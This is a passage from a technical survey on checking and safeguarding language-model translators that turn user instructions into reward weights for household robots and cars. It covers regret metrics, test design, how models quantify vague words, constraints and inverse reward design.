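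## Checking the translation and limiting the harm of errors

Corrections and questions help only if somebody notices that the weights are wrong. A designer can check a translator's accuracy by measuring the distance between its weights and reference weights treated as correct. A second test measures how much value the user loses when the robot acts on the translator's weights. In a third, the user chooses between the resulting behaviours. These tests can disagree about which of two translators is better.

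### Distance, regret and choice

Let J(π) be the vector of returns from a policy π, which earlier sections wrote as V. If w* stands for the user's true weights and ŵ for the translator's estimate, then

regret = w*·J(π for w*) − w*·J(π for ŵ).

Both terms use the true weights. The first is the best score the user could get, and the second is the score of the behaviour that the estimated weights produce.

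In the kitchen example, routes A, B and C score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) for speed and quiet. For a user whose true weight on speed is 0.6, A is worth 0.6, B 0.7 and C 0.4. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.75 are both off by 0.15, but the first still selects B, the best route for this user, while the second selects A, which is worth 0.1 less.

| Measure | Estimate of 0.45 | Estimate of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
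| Error in the weight on speed | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Cosine similarity to the true weights | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Agreement with the true ranking of routes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.1 |
| Regret if route B is blocked | 0.2 | 0 |

Cosine similarity is slightly higher for the estimate that sends the robot down the wrong route. The third row uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares how a person and a reward function rank behaviours. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The user ranks the routes B, A, C. The first estimate ranks them B, C, A and the second A, B, C, so each reverses one of the three pairs.

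*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers this coefficient to a test of the robot's performance, partly because training policies takes a lot of computation and partly because the coefficient covers all the trajectories, not just the top-ranked ones. The lower-ranked trajectories matter because the translator that does better in one house can do worse in another, as the last row of the table shows. If someone blocks route B, the estimate of 0.45 sends the robot to C, which is worth 0.2 less to the user than A, while the estimate of 0.75 no longer causes any loss.

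*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes that running the robot to measure regret gives an answer only for the environment in which it runs. The paper proposes EPIC, a distance between reward functions that bounds regret in unseen environments too. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data on which regret can still be high. The main cause is that training moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data. *Do We Use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2022) reviewed measures used in human-robot interaction and found that most fall into two classes, both of which can fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour is.

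Calculating distance or regret requires the true weights, which researchers have in a simulation but not in someone's home. Wilde and colleagues therefore also used log-likelihood, which measures how probable the user's answers are under the learned weights. They consider it useful for comparing methods but hard to interpret by itself.

Asking the user to choose between two trips doesn't require knowing the true weights, but small differences take many choices to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, with β at 10, the user in the example chooses B over A 73% of the time. About 20 independent choices would usually be enough to distinguish that from guessing. If A and B differed in reward by only 0.02, the user would choose B 55% of the time, and the test would need about 400 choices.

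A choice between two trips also cannot capture a person's wishes about the robot's behaviour as a whole. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such wishes "inseparable" because what they imply for one case depends on the others. A parent with children in two bedrooms might want the robot's noise split between the rooms, so the better route tonight depends on which one it took last night. In their simulations, Flanigan and Si also found that letting people report indecision can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. A choice test should therefore include "I can't decide" as an answer.

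### What a sound test would include

Checking the translation first requires two simple baselines, equal weights and keyword matching. As the ChatGPT scores showed, a cosine similarity is hard to interpret without the score for equal weights. The keyword baseline could put 0.6 on speed if the instruction contains "quick", "hurry" or "late", and use similar word lists for the other objectives. This baseline should do well on "be quick" and badly on "my child is asleep". If a language model can't beat it on instructions like "my child is asleep", the designer could use the word lists instead and save several seconds per request.

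The test should give each instruction in several wordings and measure how much the weights change and how often the route changes. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers kept an object in the same place and changed only the instruction to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Paraphrasing the instruction affected the model's performance, as did giving too little or too much detail. When told to "put the apple away", the arm at first moved at random. π0.5 controls the arm directly, so a translator might be more or less sensitive to wording. Few of the studies in earlier sections checked this.

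Running the same wording several times shows how much of a difference in results is due to chance. The designer should test in houses not used to write the prompt or choose its examples, and the houses should differ in the weights at which the best route changes. Otherwise, a translator could have zero regret in every house because the same wide range of weights selects the best route in each. Reporting the worst regret alongside the average would reveal a translator that is usually harmless but occasionally sends the robot through the nursery.

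The reference weights should come from the people who give the instructions. In the test by Hwang and colleagues they came from experts, and in the test by Sethuraman and colleagues they came from the researchers. A designer could estimate each user's weights from the user's choices between trips in the test houses, then estimate them again a week later. If a user's two sets of weights match only roughly, a translator whose weights differ from the user's by the same amount may be as accurate as the test can show.

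It also helps to score the interpretation of an instruction separately from the weights. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns rewards from demonstrations and language, first rewrites an ambiguous instruction as one or more clear ones. On average, 76.4% of these attempts included an instruction with the intended meaning. If a translator had the same success rate, nearly a quarter of its weight vectors would be based on a misreading, and choosing the weights more accurately wouldn't correct them.

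### How consistently language models put numbers on vague words

Three studies from 2026 measured how language models turn vague words into numbers, though none involved reward weights. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and recorded the share of time the model set. With the randomness setting at zero, ten such words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "moderately" gave 45%.

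When the instruction included the current share, that number affected the result much more than the word did. Starting from 0% or 5%, strong words gave results about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. Starting from 75%, all ten words gave 80%. At 89%, the model declined to act in 29 of 30 runs for "dramatically" but in only 2 of 30 for "drastically". If a translator behaved like this, a user whose speed weight was already high would get the same result from "slightly faster" and "drastically faster".

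Tabach tested one model on one task and had no human answers for comparison, so people might also fail to distinguish some of these words. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the model gave more than one value for four of the ten words over 30 runs when it wasn't given the current share. It translated every request for an exact number correctly, which fits the driving experiments, where copying a target speed was much easier than choosing weights for a smooth ride.

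*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to place 11 probability expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The models kept the words in the usual order but gave most of them higher numbers than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across repeated runs but increased the differences between models. Agreement between one model's repeated runs is therefore not evidence that its number is right.

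Their round-trip test would be easy to adapt to weights. The model chooses a phrase for a number and then, in a separate conversation, gives a number for that phrase. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Four of the models did worse than the expected error of 25 from always answering 50. A designer could ask the translator to describe weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in words, then to convert the description back into weights. A large error would be a good reason to reject the model, but a small one would show only that the model is consistent with itself. In early trials, some models reversed the scale, as Gemini may have done in the navigation study.

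Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the models with a table of 115 expressions drawn from studies of human judgement and also found substantial differences. They address this by learning a number for each expression from how often a model's answers are correct when it uses that expression. A robot designer could similarly learn what ratio "much more important" stands for from the trips that users accept after saying it. This would replace the designer's guess with evidence, but it would need many trips, and the ratio might differ between users.

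### When the request and the objectives don't match

Even a translator that chooses numbers perfectly will fail if no objective measures what the user wants, as with noise for the household robot. If it must return weights, it will return them even then. A designer can instead let it say that it cannot express the request and offer the nearest alternative, such as "I can't measure noise, but I can avoid the tiled hall". *Hey Robot!* includes a similar check and writes a new cost term when the existing ones are inadequate.

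This depends on the translator detecting the gap, and an objective with a broad name such as "safety" can seem to cover a request that it doesn't. The refusals in Tabach's experiment also depended on which of two near-synonyms the instruction contained. A test should therefore include requests that the objectives can't express, and count how many of them the translator accepts and how many ordinary requests it wrongly refuses.

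In other cases the objective exists, but its reward is a poor measure of what its name describes. For example, the request for efficiency shortened the robot's path but more than doubled its trip time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function, regardless of the learning algorithm. Users can't run such checks, but they can judge a preview of the route. In the kitchen example, the preview "I'll go through the hall, which takes 14 seconds" lets the user reject A without knowing that the translator had set the speed weight to 0.75.

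A preview is only as accurate as the robot's prediction of its own trip, and a person who steps into the corridor can make it wrong. It also covers only one trip. If it is a line on a map, it doesn't show how loud the motor will be. Users may stop paying attention to previews, as they may with repeated questions.

### When a request for speed makes the robot less careful

If the weights must sum to 1, raising the weight on speed lowers the others, possibly including safety. A minimum weight for safety limits this. With a minimum of 0.2, the weight on speed can be at most four times the weight on safety, and with a minimum of 0.1, at most nine times. A large enough time saving can still outweigh the safety penalty, and the effect of the minimum depends on the units of the rewards.

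The ratio between the weights matters more than the size of either one. In the driving system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a passenger said, "We are very late, please be quick." The language model rated speed 9 and collision risk 5, and its six ratings averaged 4.33. The weight on collision risk was therefore 15% above the expert's standard value, so it would have passed a check for a minimum value. But the weight on speed rose by 108%, which made speed count 1.8 times as much relative to collision risk as the expert intended.

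The readback told this passenger that the car would speed up but "still be cautious about safety". That matches the weight on collision risk, but it is misleading given the ratio. A readback can reveal that the model misunderstood the request, but it describes the intended change, not the effect of the new weights. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether language models' explanations are faithful, and they rely on the passenger to ask for changes during the drive. A program could instead base the readback on the planner's predictions, such as how much closer the car will pass to other vehicles, so that passengers approve something they can check.

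### When the robot misreads the scene

If a vision model misses a person, the translator can lower the weight on human distance while that person is nearby. A designer could let a scene description raise a safety weight immediately but lower it only when another sensor, such as a laser scanner, also shows that the space is empty. This rule doesn't help if both sensors miss the person, and it would sometimes make the robot slow down for people who aren't there.

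The stronger protection is a constraint outside the weights. The planner still maximises w·J(π), but only over policies that satisfy a fixed limit the translator cannot change. Suppose the kitchen robot must score at least 0.5 for quiet at night. This rules out route A, so the planner selects B even if the estimated weight is 0.75 or 1. The regret for the user with a true weight of 0.6 falls from 0.1 to 0.

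Constraints have drawbacks. If someone blocks route B, the robot has to take C, although this user would have preferred A. If C is also blocked, no route satisfies the limit. Constraints also rely on perception, because a robot can't stay a metre away from someone it hasn't detected.

Some systems have less protection than the word "constraint" suggests. Sethuraman and colleagues describe collision avoidance as a non-negotiable constraint, but the navigation policy they build on adds its collision penalty to the same total as the user's preferences. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system applies its fixed collision penalty only when the predicted probability of collision is above 5%. Below that, the language model's rating determines how heavily the system penalizes risk.

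### Treating the stated weights as evidence

The methods so far try to produce a correct weight vector or restrict what an incorrect one can do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a written reward function as evidence about what its writer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the writer had in mind. This resembles the speaker models described earlier, with the reward's writer as the speaker.

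Their main assumption is that people tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in those situations. If w̃ is the stated weight vector and J̃ is the vector of returns from the behaviour it produces there, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β w·J̃) / Z(w) × P(w).

P(w) is the prior, and a larger β means a more careful author. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every weight vector the author could have stated, so it measures how well the alternatives would have served someone with weights w. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations is equivalent to assuming that the author gave β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour.

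Suppose a user tries out the kitchen robot, sets the weight on speed to 0.5 and is satisfied when it takes route B. The table assumes that β is 10, that every true weight was equally likely beforehand, and that the user could have stated any weight from 0 to 1.

| True weight on speed | Probability relative to a true weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.68 |
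| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.18 |

The stated number affects the result only through the route it selects. If the user had set the weight to 0.35, the robot would still have taken B and the table would be the same. The robot has learned that the weight is probably between 0.3 and 0.7, but not that it is close to 0.5.

In the carpeted house from earlier, every weight in that range selects route A, so the robot can go ahead. If someone blocks B in the original house, weights below 0.5 select C and weights above 0.5 select A, and the stated 0.5 gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing worst cases doesn't help, because both routes have a worst score of 0.3 over the range, so this is a good time for the robot to ask a question.

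The method is most useful when an objective made no difference to the robot's behaviour in the original situations. Someone who lives alone might give distance from people a weight of 0 and never see a problem, because any other weight would have produced the same behaviour with nobody else in the house. When guests arrive, the robot should not take the 0 to mean that the user doesn't mind if it brushes past them. Nor should it infer this from an instruction such as "just be quick", spoken when nobody else was home.

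Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a grid world called Lavaland. On training maps without lava, the designer's reward makes a robot head for a target and prefer dirt to grass. The test maps are 5% lava, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it because the reward doesn't discourage this. The robot that used inverse reward design sampled possible weights from its belief and planned for the worst of them at each step, so it avoided lava much more reliably. This worked even when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of the terrain and no direct label for lava. It worked less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

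A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. At home, such a robot might refuse to cross a new rug. The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because adding the same constant to one objective's return for every option can change which option looks safest. The experiments used small maps and linear rewards, and the robot had to solve a planning problem many times to update its belief. A weight-conditioned policy would avoid much of that planning.

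Two follow-ups from 2018 suit household instructions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward. If the kitchen setting implies a speed weight between 0.3 and 0.7, and a setting for another floor implies one above 0.5, the user's weight is probably between 0.5 and 0.7. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set a designer can state. A robot that can estimate how loud it is could therefore consider the possibility that its user cares about noise, even though the weight vector has no entry for it.
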